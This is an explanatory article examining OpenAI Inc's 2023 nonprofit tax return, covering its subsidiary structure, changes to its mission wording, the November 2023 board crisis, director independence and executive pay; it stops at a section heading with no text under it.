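# OpenAI's Form 990 for 2023: directors, pay and finances in the year of the board crisis

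## What the return is, and which OpenAI it describes

OpenAI's Form 990 for 2023 is the public tax return of OpenAI Inc, a Delaware nonprofit with its office in San Francisco. In 2023 the nonprofit controlled the companies that develop and sell ChatGPT, and that November its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. The return, formally titled *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, covers 1 January to 31 December 2023. Altman signed it under penalties of perjury on 13 November 2024. It lists the nonprofit's directors and officers, their pay, and the nonprofit's own income, spending and assets. It does not include ChatGPT's revenue or the billions of dollars that Microsoft and other investors put into the business.

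### Who must file, and why a 2023 return appeared in November 2024

A Form 990 is an information return that most US organizations claiming exemption from federal income tax must file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. According to the *Openai Inc* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, an organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may use a shorter form, and one with under $50,000 in revenue need only send an electronic postcard. OpenAI Inc had $5.4 million in revenue in 2023 and $22.7 million in assets at the end of the year, so it had to file the full form.

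Much of Form 990 is a questionnaire, and certain answers require the filer to attach a schedule with more detail. For example, Schedule R lists related organizations, meaning entities tied to the filer by control, and Schedule O contains written explanations. Section 6104 of the federal tax code requires a charity to let the public inspect its Form 990, its application for exemption (Form 1023) and any return it files on unrelated business income (Form 990-T).

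Altman signed the return on 13 November 2024, almost eleven months after the end of the tax year, which is an ordinary gap. Calendar-year organizations had to file by 15 May (IRS, 2024), but those that file Form 8868 automatically get six more months. The extended deadline for a 2023 return was therefore 15 November 2024, two days after Altman signed.

OpenAI appears to use the extension routinely. Its return for 2022 includes a Form 8868 requesting time until 15 November 2023. That request was unrelated to the board crisis, which broke out two days after that date. Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, which was the extended deadline because the 15th was a Saturday. Under the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates*, a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day.

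Reporters had the 2023 return within a week. In *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows*, a Bloomberg story of 20 November also carried by *Fortune*, Carson and Metz (2024) warned that the delay and the number of related companies left "only limited visibility" into OpenAI's finances. The delay mattered because OpenAI was changing quickly. By the time the story ran, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, a director for most of 2023, had left the company, and it had raised $6.6 billion in a single round the month before.

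### The companies below the nonprofit

OpenAI Inc did not run ChatGPT directly. It owned all of a company called OpenAI GP LLC, and through that company it controlled the rest. In Schedule R OpenAI lists six entities:

| Entity | Treatment for US tax | Directly controlled by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GP LLC | Disregarded (the IRS treats it as part of its owner) | OpenAI Inc |
| OpenAI Global LLC | Partnership | OpenAI GP LLC |
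| OpenAI Holdings LLC | Partnership | OpenAI GP LLC |
| Aestas LLC | Partnership | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI LLC | Corporation | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OAI Corporation | Corporation | OpenAI Holdings LLC |

OpenAI described the activity of all six as "Research and Technology", which doesn't distinguish them. OpenAI Global LLC looks like the operating business, because every transaction with a related organization that OpenAI itemizes is with it. The nonprofit leased property to it for $2.4 million, shared paid employees with it and received $535,966 from it as reimbursement for expenses. Aestas LLC, according to Carson and Metz, oversees the equity of employees and investors. OpenAI Holdings LLC was presumably a company for holding interests in others, as its name suggests, though the only role Schedule R records for it is controlling OAI Corporation. The nonprofit exercised control through OpenAI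 GP LLC. "GP" is the usual abbreviation for general partner, the partner that manages a partnership, and OpenAI ticked "yes" when asked whether it had that managing role in the three partnerships.

The arrangement was new. On the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, OpenAI had listed a simpler set: OpenAI L.P., Aestas L.P. and OpenAI LLC, with OpenAI GP LLC above them. OpenAI L.P. is gone from the 2023 list, and OpenAI Global, OpenAI Holdings and OAI Corporation are the additions. (The column for legal domicile needs some caution. OpenAI put down California for all six in 2023, but a year earlier it had put down Delaware for OpenAI LLC, under the same tax number.)

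The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries but did not fully own them. In Schedule R, OpenAI explains that the subsidiaries had a "capped profit structure", in which investors and employees held interests with a ceiling on what they could earn. The nonprofit had "a small investment interest" in exchange for the assets it first put in, plus a right to all profits distributed above the ceiling. This contradicts *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, a Scientific American article about the November 2023 crisis, which describes the nonprofit as "fully" owning the for-profit that sells ChatGPT.

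This explains why ChatGPT's revenue is missing. A Form 990 covers the filer and any entity that the IRS disregards, so the nonprofit's return includes OpenAI GP LLC but not the partnerships. A partnership divides its income among its partners as their agreement specifies, and only the nonprofit's share would have appeared on its return. OpenAI states that the nonprofit was allocated no income or loss in 2023. The two corporations pay tax on their own profits, which reach an owner only as dividends, and OpenAI answered "no" to the question about dividends from related organizations. This separation was deliberate. OpenAI says that it protected the nonprofit's exemption partly by "setting up a structure" in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through".

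The investors' money does not appear on the return because Microsoft and the others used it to buy interests in the for-profit companies, and the charity received none of it. *Scientific American* puts Microsoft's January 2023 investment at $10 billion, nearly two thousand times the nonprofit's total revenue for the year.

Readers can still misread the return because its descriptions cover more than its figures do. Under program accomplishments, OpenAI describes the release of GPT-4, free public access to ChatGPT, and more than $15 million in grants and credits for using its models, all achieved through the nonprofit's "control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". The $2.7 million in expenses listed beside that description is the nonprofit's alone.

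The return is inconsistent about whether OpenAI had a written joint venture policy. OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether the nonprofit followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures with taxable companies and took steps to protect its exemption. But in Schedule O it explains that it has no such policy and took other "extensive steps", such as keeping control of the subsidiaries and requiring their governing documents to put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing profit. The explanation is probably accurate, because it is more specific than the "yes" and repeats what OpenAI had written a year earlier.

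The difference between control and ownership also matters for accounts of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group. In 2023 it had controlled everything with a small financial interest. The Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board, so its 26% holding is not 26% of control. *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, Ebrahim's February 2026 article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, notes this power of appointment but concludes that the nonprofit board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

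### The mission, with and without "safely"

OpenAI Inc is exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3), which covers organizations with charitable, scientific, educational and similar purposes. The IRS therefore first asks such filers for a short description of their mission. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that this description has some legal weight, since the IRS can use it to judge whether an organization is keeping to its purpose.

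On the 2023 return OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added that it aimed to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The text for 2022 is the same. Then, in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, the whole passage shrank to a single sentence. The mission was now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

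Ebrahim studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, and his annotations appear on The Conversation's copy of the 2023 return. He drew wide attention to the change and sees the removal of "safely" and "unconstrained" as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products. He also argues that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

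How much the deletion proves depends partly on how long the deleted words had been there. Willison, a software developer, compared the mission text in all nine returns. From 2016, OpenAI said it aimed to help the world build "safe AI technology". In 2018 it dropped a passage about openness and working as part of a larger community. In its *Form 990* for 2020, it shortened "benefit humanity as a whole" to "benefit humanity". In 2021 OpenAI said it would build safe AI itself, and it added the word "safely" only in 2022.

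The word "safely" was in only two earlier filings, not all of them, as Gioino (2026) writes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Her list of six wordings also shows five changes, not the six in the title. She calls the 2024 return the last on which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, which is doubtful because the Foundation remains a nonprofit. OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" on all eight returns from 2016 to 2023, so the removal of that phrase is a sharper break than the removal of "safely".

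OpenAI has partly explained the change. Gioino quotes a passage in which the company says that it "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. It adds that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which is to benefit humanity. The passage gives no reason for dropping "safely". According to Gioino, it came with the announcement of the restructuring, so it cannot be a reply to Ebrahim.

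OpenAI was already using the short version before November 2025, in a post of 27 December 2024 that argued for a new structure (OpenAI 2024). Opponents of that structure relied on the same words, which is a bigger problem for Ebrahim's reading. Legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees addressed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the founding document that defines its legal purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The signers treated that purpose as a strong protection against private gain.

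On this evidence, the 2024 return brought the tax form into line with the articles. It is weak evidence that OpenAI abandoned a legal commitment to safety that autumn. Ebrahim's narrower point is better supported. Under the restructuring terms that he describes, directors must consider only the mission, and not financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts the nonprofit's safety committee, whose only duty is to the mission, as a critical responsibility that the nonprofit kept. These decisions therefore depend heavily on what the mission requires, and including the word "safely" in its text would have left less room for dispute.

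OpenAI made a smaller cut a year earlier, which a comparison of mission statements alone would miss. On the 2022 return OpenAI wrote that its related organizations were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and that they were to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". On the 2023 return the sentence ends at "mission". The underlying duty may not have changed. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, under which duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

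### Which other documents the public could see

Answering questions like these depends more on the articles, bylaws and operating agreements than on a tax form. On line 19 of the form's governance section, the IRS asks each filer whether the public could see its financial statements, its governing documents and its policy on conflicts of interest that year, and if so how. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" for 2022 and "No documents available to the public except as required by law" for 2023.

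Federal law requires a charity to make its Form 990, exemption application and Form 990-T available for public inspection. The application includes the founding documents as they stood when OpenAI applied. The law does not require a charity to publish later bylaws, a conflict of interest policy or financial statements, so OpenAI was free to answer as it did for 2023. It gave no reason on the return for the change.

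The financial statements are probably the greatest loss to an outsider. OpenAI reports that independent auditors examined its consolidated accounts for 2023, which combine the nonprofit with companies it controlled. Those accounts would have covered much of what the Form 990 leaves out about the business, but the policy on line 19 did not require OpenAI to show them to people who asked.

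## Who governed OpenAI in 2023: directors, officers and independence

Because the nonprofit controlled the companies behind ChatGPT, its directors had final authority over all of OpenAI. OpenAI reports three directors on the front page of its 2023 return, but that counts only those serving on 31 December. The list of directors and officers names thirteen people, eleven of whom sat on the board at some point in the year. Schedule O gives the dates they joined or left.

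### From nine directors to three

The year began with the nine directors whom OpenAI had reported at the end of 2022. The dates in Schedule O then give this count:

| Date in 2023 | Change | Directors left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | None | 9 |
| 6 February | Reid Hoffman leaves | 8 |
| 25 February | Shivon Zilis leaves | 7 |
| 31 May | Will Hurd leaves | 6 |
| 19 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman leave | 4 |
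| 29 November | Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley leave; Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers join | 3 |

Only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, served all year.

The early departures drew little notice. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in AI companies. Hurd, a former congressman, was about to run for president. But the departures reduced the board from nine directors to six, which lowered a simple majority from five votes to four. From June, half of the directors worked for OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and half did not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). The three outsiders needed the vote of one insider to remove Altman.

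Sutskever, the chief scientist, described his part in Altman's removal under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. (Musk had been a director until February 2018, according to the list at ProPublica.) Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The dates in Schedule O fit that account, but they don't show how Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted.

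### The crisis, and what the return leaves out

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Altman would no longer be chief executive or a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as chair of the board but remain president, and he quit the same day. Late on Sunday the 19th the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late on the 21st OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. It confirmed his return on the 29th and said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

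OpenAI gives no reason for firing Altman on its Form 990, and the form does not require one. The accounts available elsewhere come from interested parties. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full text, of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the firing followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances; the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Sutskever's account carries some weight because he gave it under oath, but he had helped to fire Altman and acknowledged that much of his material came from Murati.

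### Two missing days and a missing chief executive

The dates on the return do not quite match these events. Schedule O lists Altman as a director and chief executive "Through November 19", two days after OpenAI announced his removal. It gives the same end date for Brockman's time as a director. But the November 17 announcement described a four-person board of Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

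Murati is not listed in 2023 or in any other year that ProPublica covers, from 2016 to 2024. Low pay cannot explain her absence, because the form requires filers to list all current officers "regardless of amount of compensation", and OpenAI listed Shear, whom it paid $3,720.

The two mismatches may have a single cause. The return lists Altman as chief executive until the 19th, Shear from the 19th to the 29th, and Altman again from the 29th, which leaves no time when Murati was chief executive. Whoever prepared the return may have started from Shear's appointment and worked backward, or the board may have completed some formal step on the 19th that it had announced on the 17th. Murati may also have been interim head of the operating company and never an officer of the nonprofit, although the announcement made no such distinction. A simple mistake is possible too, and the return doesn't contain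 enough information to tell which explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI used formal dates, at least for the end of the crisis. Carson and Metz wrote that Shear's tenure "appeared to last for about three days", but it was ten days in the filing. Both figures make sense if the reporters counted to the agreement in principle and OpenAI counted to the formal handover a week later.

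The two-day discrepancy matters more for the board than for the payroll because it affects how many directors were entitled to vote during that weekend's negotiations. There were six if Altman and Brockman remained directors until the 19th, or four if the announcement was right.

### Why only the old board could elect a new one

OpenAI Inc's directors in effect chose their own colleagues and successors. The organization had no shareholders, who can usually vote out a company's directors. It had members, who in a nonprofit are the people with a legal right to take part in its governance, but OpenAI explains in Schedule O that its members are "the individuals that serve from time to time as the directors". The members elect the directors and approve amendments to the governing documents and certain material transactions.

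Between 19 and 29 November, only Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could elect directors. Microsoft, which had put billions into the for-profit business under the nonprofit, had no vote, and neither did the employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The letter also asked the board to appoint new directors, such as Taylor and Hurd, which only the existing board could do. If all four directors had resigned at once, the nonprofit would have had no members left to elect replacements.

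Taylor and Summers could join the board only if the four directors who had removed Altman elected them. The dates allow for this, since three directors served "through" 29 November and two "from" it, so the outgoing and incoming directors could overlap on that day. Outside pressure clearly drove the result by persuading those four directors.

OpenAI explains this rule correctly in Schedule O, but its answers elsewhere on the form could mislead a quick reader. It answered "yes" when asked whether the nonprofit had members and whether members or other persons could elect directors. Those questions are meant to reveal power outside the board. In its 2025 instructions, the IRS excludes members of the governing body from its definition of "member" and tells filers not to count an election right when the directors are the only members. Under those instructions, "no" looks like the better answer.

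### What "independent" means on the form

OpenAI reports all three year-end directors as independent. The IRS guidance page *Form 990 Part VI* requires filers to use a four-part test of independence, and warns that this test will differ from other definitions, such as those in state law or an organization's own conflict of interest policy. For example, OpenAI's website in 2023 described its independent directors as people who held no equity in OpenAI, which is not a condition of the IRS test.

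NRC Health's *Downloadable Takeaway Definition of Independent Director* (2023), a handout for healthcare boards, reproduces the rule as it stood that November. All four conditions must hold "at all times during the organization's tax year":

1. The director received no pay as an officer or employee of the organization or of a related organization (there is a narrow religious exception).
2. The director received no more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor. Reasonable pay for serving on the board does not count toward this limit, according to Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025).
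3. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction that the organization has to report on Schedule L, the schedule for dealings with insiders.
4. Neither of them took part in a transaction with a related organization that would belong on Schedule L if the related organization had to file one.

D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers clearly meet the first two conditions, since the return shows no pay of any kind for them in 2023. They appear to meet the third as well. OpenAI answered "no" to every question about transactions with insiders, and the nonprofit had little money for transactions with anyone. Apart from grants, it spent $225,134 that year, two-thirds of it on accountants.

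The fourth condition is the difficult one, because OpenAI's customers and suppliers dealt with the for-profit companies, and those dealings do not appear on the return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023), a company is an "interested person" if directors, officers or other insiders, separately or together, own more than 35% of it. Business with such a company is reportable if payments in the year total more than $100,000, or if a single transaction exceeds the greater of $10,000 or 1% of the filer's revenue.

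D'Angelo's role at Quora raises the question of whether he was independent in 2023. Quora runs Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. Critics pointed out during the crisis that this made him both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. The IRS test for independence does not consider competition. Payments from Quora to OpenAI could matter, but only if D'Angelo and other insiders owned more than 35% of Quora, and the return has no information on Quora's ownership. If they did, the payments would not be exempt even if Quora paid the same prices as everyone else, because the exception for ordinary business on public terms covers only publicly traded companies, and Quora is private.

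Taylor's position was similar. In 2023 he co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. He joined the OpenAI board only on 29 November, but the test covers the whole tax year. In an IRS example, a director appointed partway through the year has a child who part-owns a law firm, and the organization must report all its payments to the firm that year, including those made before the appointment. The return doesn't show whether Sierra and OpenAI did business in 2023.

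Most of the published objections concern later deals. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website from about October 2026, lists them under board governance. According to the site, Sierra is now an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", and D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman all hold equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the October 2025 restructuring agreement. Altman also has more than $2 billion of personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

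None of this shows that the answer for 2023 was wrong, because the Cerebras contract came two years too late to affect it and Altman was not among the three directors. But the contract does show how permissive the IRS's independence test is. A director with a small stake in Cerebras could still pass it, however large the contract, provided that he and other insiders together owned no more than 35% of the company.

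In the return, OpenAI comes closest to addressing such worries when it describes its conflict of interest policy. It reports that the policy was in writing, that directors and officers had to disclose their interests every year, and that it enforced the policy consistently. Asked how it did so, OpenAI wrote that the secretary "reminds board members and officers annually of the policy" and answers their questions, the same description it gave for 2022. It does not explain who decides whether a conflict exists, who reviews it, or what restrictions apply to the person concerned, such as staying out of the vote, although the IRS asks filers to cover these points.

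"Three out of three" is probably correct as an answer to the IRS's question, but it is weak evidence that the directors had no commercial interest in OpenAI's decisions. It is also a poor guide to how the board had changed. For 2022 OpenAI reported six independent directors out of nine, which fits a count of everyone except the three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. (Zilis and Hurd had each received $75,000 from a related organization that year, so OpenAI presumably treated the money as pay for board service.) The share rose from two-thirds to all mostly because the three employees left the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the outsiders who voted to fire Altman, would apparently have counted as independent too.

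### Two more "no" answers

OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether any director, officer or key employee had a family or business relationship with another. Their ties to OpenAI itself fall under the independence test and Schedule L. Ordinary commercial dealings between two listed people may not count as a business relationship, because the IRS makes an "ordinary course of business" exception for this question that does not apply to Schedule L.

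Even so, the answer is open to question. Under the IRS instructions, two people have a business relationship if both are directors, officers or more-than-10% owners of the same business, though serving together on the board of a tax-exempt organization does not count. Altman and Brockman were chief executive and president of OpenAI's business, and the return lists each as working 35 hours a week for related organizations. If both were formally officers of OpenAI Global LLC, the answer under a literal reading would be "yes". OpenAI may have thought the rule did not cover its own subsidiaries, or the two men may have held their formal titles in different companies. Any mistake would be technical, since nobody was misled about whether they worked together.

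OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether the nonprofit had made significant changes to its governing documents since it filed its previous return, although it replaced almost its entire board in 2023. The answer can still be correct, because new directors can join under existing bylaws. If it is, the bylaws must have allowed the board to shrink from nine to three without a significant amendment. The rule that directors are the only members was probably not new either, even though OpenAI had not described it on the 2022 return.

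Some governance rules did change. For 2022, OpenAI reported that it had no whistleblower policy and would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". For 2023, it reported having one. The IRS allows a "yes" on policies only if the board adopted them by the end of the tax year, so at least part of the update should date from before 2024. But a whistleblower policy is not a governing document, and OpenAI announced its new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict of interest policy only in March 2024. Its "no" on changes to governing documents is therefore plausible. An outsider would need the bylaws to check it, and OpenAI was not offering those to the public.

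### The board since 2023

Altman ended 2023 as chief executive but not as a director. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of Instacart. Under the election rule, the choice was up to Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. ProPublica lists all nine as directors on the 2024 return. Brockman came back as president but not as a director.

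OpenAI states on its 2023 return that an audit committee made up only of independent directors reviewed and approved the form before the full board received it. The accounting team, the secretary and the outside preparer had reviewed the previous year's return before the board approved it. Altman signed the 2023 return in November 2024, so the new procedure belongs to the enlarged board, which could divide its work, and not to the three directors counted on the front page.

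Simo later left the board to run OpenAI's applications business, and Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY while considering a stock market listing that could come in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

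That brought the board to eleven, with Taylor still chair and D'Angelo still a director. Everyone except Kolter and Christiano also sits on the board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the same people must put the nonprofit's mission first while they seek a higher valuation for the company. It also objects that the restructuring agreement required OpenAI to add one nonprofit-only director within a year, and that OpenAI added only one, about six weeks before the deadline.

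That objection would carry little weight under the IRS test, because sitting on a related company's board does not by itself breach any of the four conditions. If the other facts allowed it, OpenAI could report ten of its eleven directors as independent, all except Altman, while its critics would count two.

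## What the officers and directors were paid, and what the pay table omits

Five of the thirteen directors and officers on the 2023 return received a total of $884,460 in pay. The other eight, all outside directors, received nothing.

### Three columns and five people

Form 990 splits each person's pay into three columns. The first two hold reportable compensation, meaning the amounts on a person's US wage form (W-2) or contractor forms (the 1099 series). One of them covers pay from the nonprofit and the other covers pay from related organizations, which here means OpenAI's for-profit companies. The third column is an estimate of other compensation from either source, such as health insurance. OpenAI gave these figures:

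| Person | From the nonprofit | From related organizations | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Clark, secretary and treasurer | $50,000 | $325,000 | $22,354 | $397,354 |
| Ilya Sutskever, director | $0 | $300,000 | $22,201 | $322,201 |
| Greg Brockman, director | $0 | $65,000 | $20,184 | $85,184 |
| Sam Altman, director and chief executive | $0 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
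| Emmett Shear, interim chief executive | $3,720 | $0 | $0 | $3,720 |

The $76,001 that most headlines gave for Altman consists of $64,957 in pay and $11,044 in other compensation. OpenAI did not itemize the $11,044, because Schedule J, which holds the details of pay, covers only people whose total exceeds $150,000. Clark and Sutskever were above that threshold, and OpenAI classed all of their other compensation as nontaxable benefits. Altman's $11,044 probably consisted of nontaxable benefits too.

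Carson and Metz quote Altman saying he gets paid "whatever the minimum for health insurance is". That seems almost literally true. His reportable pay for 2022 was $62,400, exactly the minimum salary that year for a full-time employee of a large California employer to be exempt from overtime. The 2023 minimum was $64,480, about $500 less than he received that year.

Schedule J shows no bonuses for anyone on the list, and Clark's and Sutskever's reportable pay was all base salary. OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether anyone listed had received a severance payment. That question covers the for-profit companies too, so Altman apparently received no severance when the board removed him.

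The table omits most of the people who built GPT-4. The form asks for the filer's five highest-paid employees above $100,000, in addition to its officers and directors, but OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had only two employees in 2023. The researchers worked for the companies underneath it, so the 2023 return is a poor guide to what OpenAI's leading researchers earned. The early returns give a fair idea of their pay. In 2016 the nonprofit employed the researchers itself and had no equity to offer them, and ProPublica lists $1.9 million in pay for Sutskever that year and $808,243 for the research scientist Ian Goodfellow.

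### Errors in the press coverage

Carson and Metz reported the totals for Altman, Sutskever and Shear correctly. They also calculated that Shear earned $338.18 a day, which is right if he served eleven days, counting both 19 and 29 November. Business Today (2024) repeated the $338.18 but called the period ten days, which would give $372. OpenAI reported only the $3,720 total, so neither daily rate can be used to tell how it calculated his pay.

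TechSpot made a larger mistake by naming Sutskever as OpenAI's highest earner and putting Clark second, with $322,201 for both men. Clark was the highest earner, by about $75,000. His total is easy to get wrong because Schedule J lists his pay on two rows, $50,000 from the nonprofit and $347,354 from related organizations, with no combined figure. TechSpot also assigned Altman's $76,001 to 2022 in one sentence and to 2023, the correct year, in the next.

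In August 2025 Fortune (2025) wrote that Altman was "earning an annual salary of $76,001". This was the newest public figure at the time, but it was more than a year and a half old, and about a seventh of it was not salary. Altman signed the return for 2024 in November 2025. According to ProPublica, his reportable pay that year barely changed, at $65,638, while his other compensation more than quadrupled to $48,036, bringing his total to $113,674.

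These slips all concern small amounts. A sentence in the Carson and Metz story matters more. It says the filing "does not include any equity-based compensation" that the named officers may have received. The filing does leave out the dollar amounts, but OpenAI disclosed in a note at the end of Schedule J that some of the people listed had such compensation.

### Profits interests and the $0 valuation

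In the note, OpenAI states that three of the people listed took part in an equity-based arrangement in 2023, holding profits interests issued by a related organization. A profits interest is a right to share in a partnership's future profits and growth, and these generally vested (became the holder's to keep) over continued service. OpenAI adds that the interests had "a liquidation value of $0 at grant".

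An invented example shows how a grant worth $0 can later be worth millions. Suppose a partnership worth $100 million gives an engineer 1% of any value above that amount, vesting evenly over four years. If the partnership closed that day and paid out everything it had, the existing owners would take the whole $100 million and the engineer would get nothing, so by that measure the grant is worth $0. If the partnership is worth $1.1 billion five years later, the engineer's share is 1% of the $1 billion in growth, or $10 million. If she had left after two years, she would have kept half the grant, which would then be worth $5 million.

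OpenAI's capped-profit structure could also limit the engineer's payout. If her interest were capped at $4 million, she would receive that amount and the remaining $6 million would go to the nonprofit.

The pay columns would include none of this money because they are based on wage and contractor forms. Under the two IRS procedures that OpenAI cites, receiving a profits interest in return for work is generally not taxable, even if the interest has not vested. Any later gain is the holder's share as a part-owner of the partnership, not wages. So the engineer could make $10 million while her employer accurately reported a modest salary every year.

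A buyer would have paid more than $0, because liquidation value ignores the chance of growth, which was the main appeal of owning a piece of OpenAI. The $0 also doesn't apply to the end of 2023, when an interest granted a few years earlier could have been worth much more.

The form requires a filer with such an arrangement to "list the persons and provide the applicable amounts". OpenAI named nobody and gave no amount except the $0. The three are most likely Clark, Sutskever and Brockman, because they and Altman are the only people on the list who were paid by the for-profit companies, and Altman says he has no equity. Later testimony supports this inference for two of them.

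### What the stakes were worth later

Brockman and Sutskever both testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Brockman said his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not personally invested any money in OpenAI, as reported in the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company at the $852 billion valuation given in the same story. Sutskever said his stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His stake is roughly 0.8% of the company at the same valuation.

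These values can't be applied directly to 2023. OpenAI was worth far less then, and either man may have sold some of his stake or received more since. The October 2025 restructuring also replaced the capped-profit structure. Still, the values are large enough to show that Brockman's $85,184, which accurately reports his salary and benefits, is nearly useless as a measure of what he gained from working at OpenAI.

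Musk's lawyers made the contrast a theme of the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Steven Molo asked Brockman why he had not donated most of the money to the nonprofit. Molo also questioned him about having written in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry dates from 2017, before OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

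Altman's pay in the table looks much like Brockman's, but Altman has said repeatedly that he owns no equity in OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), a Reuters report from the trial, states that he holds none directly. The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* is therefore wrong to place him among the company's largest individual shareholders.

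The word "directly" matters because it excludes indirect interests. Molo challenged Altman over his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, in which, according to The Mendocino Voice, he said he had no equity but did not mention an indirect interest. OpenAI's website did mention one that year, saying that Altman's only interest was through a small investment in OpenAI by a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. The pay table can't settle the dispute because it lists compensation, which does not include a share in an outside fund's investment.

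The pay table also omits Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as the $1.7 billion stake in the fusion company Helion Energy that The Star mentions.

### Why OpenAI answered "no" on reviewing executive pay

On its 2023 return, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether its process for setting the chief executive's pay included approval by independent people, data on comparable pay elsewhere, and a written record made at the time. It gave the same answer for other officers and key employees.

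The law does not require these steps, but a charity that follows all three gets a legal presumption that the pay was reasonable, and the IRS must then produce evidence to rebut it. The presumption matters little in Altman's case, because $76,001 is clearly not excessive pay for running OpenAI.

In Schedule O, OpenAI explains that a related organization "paid or reimbursed" the compensation of Altman and Shear, and it gives the same explanation for the other officers and key employees. This helps show where the money came from, but it is a weak reason for the missing review. Paying a salary is separate from approving it, and since the nonprofit controlled the companies that paid, its board could have reviewed the pay.

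The rules for Schedule J explain part of the gap. Under the IRS instructions, the question about how the chief executive's pay was set covers only the filer's own practices, while the questions about severance and equity also cover related organizations. This is why profits interests issued by another company appear on the nonprofit's return. But the form also requires filers to explain any methods a related organization used to set the chief executive's pay, and OpenAI wrote only the note on equity there.

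An outsider can't tell whether anyone independent approved the pay at the company level. This hardly matters for the salaries, but it matters much more for the profits interests, since a grant like Brockman's was eventually worth more than a thousand times the nonprofit's end-of-2023 assets.

### A payroll of $53,720 and an expense of zero

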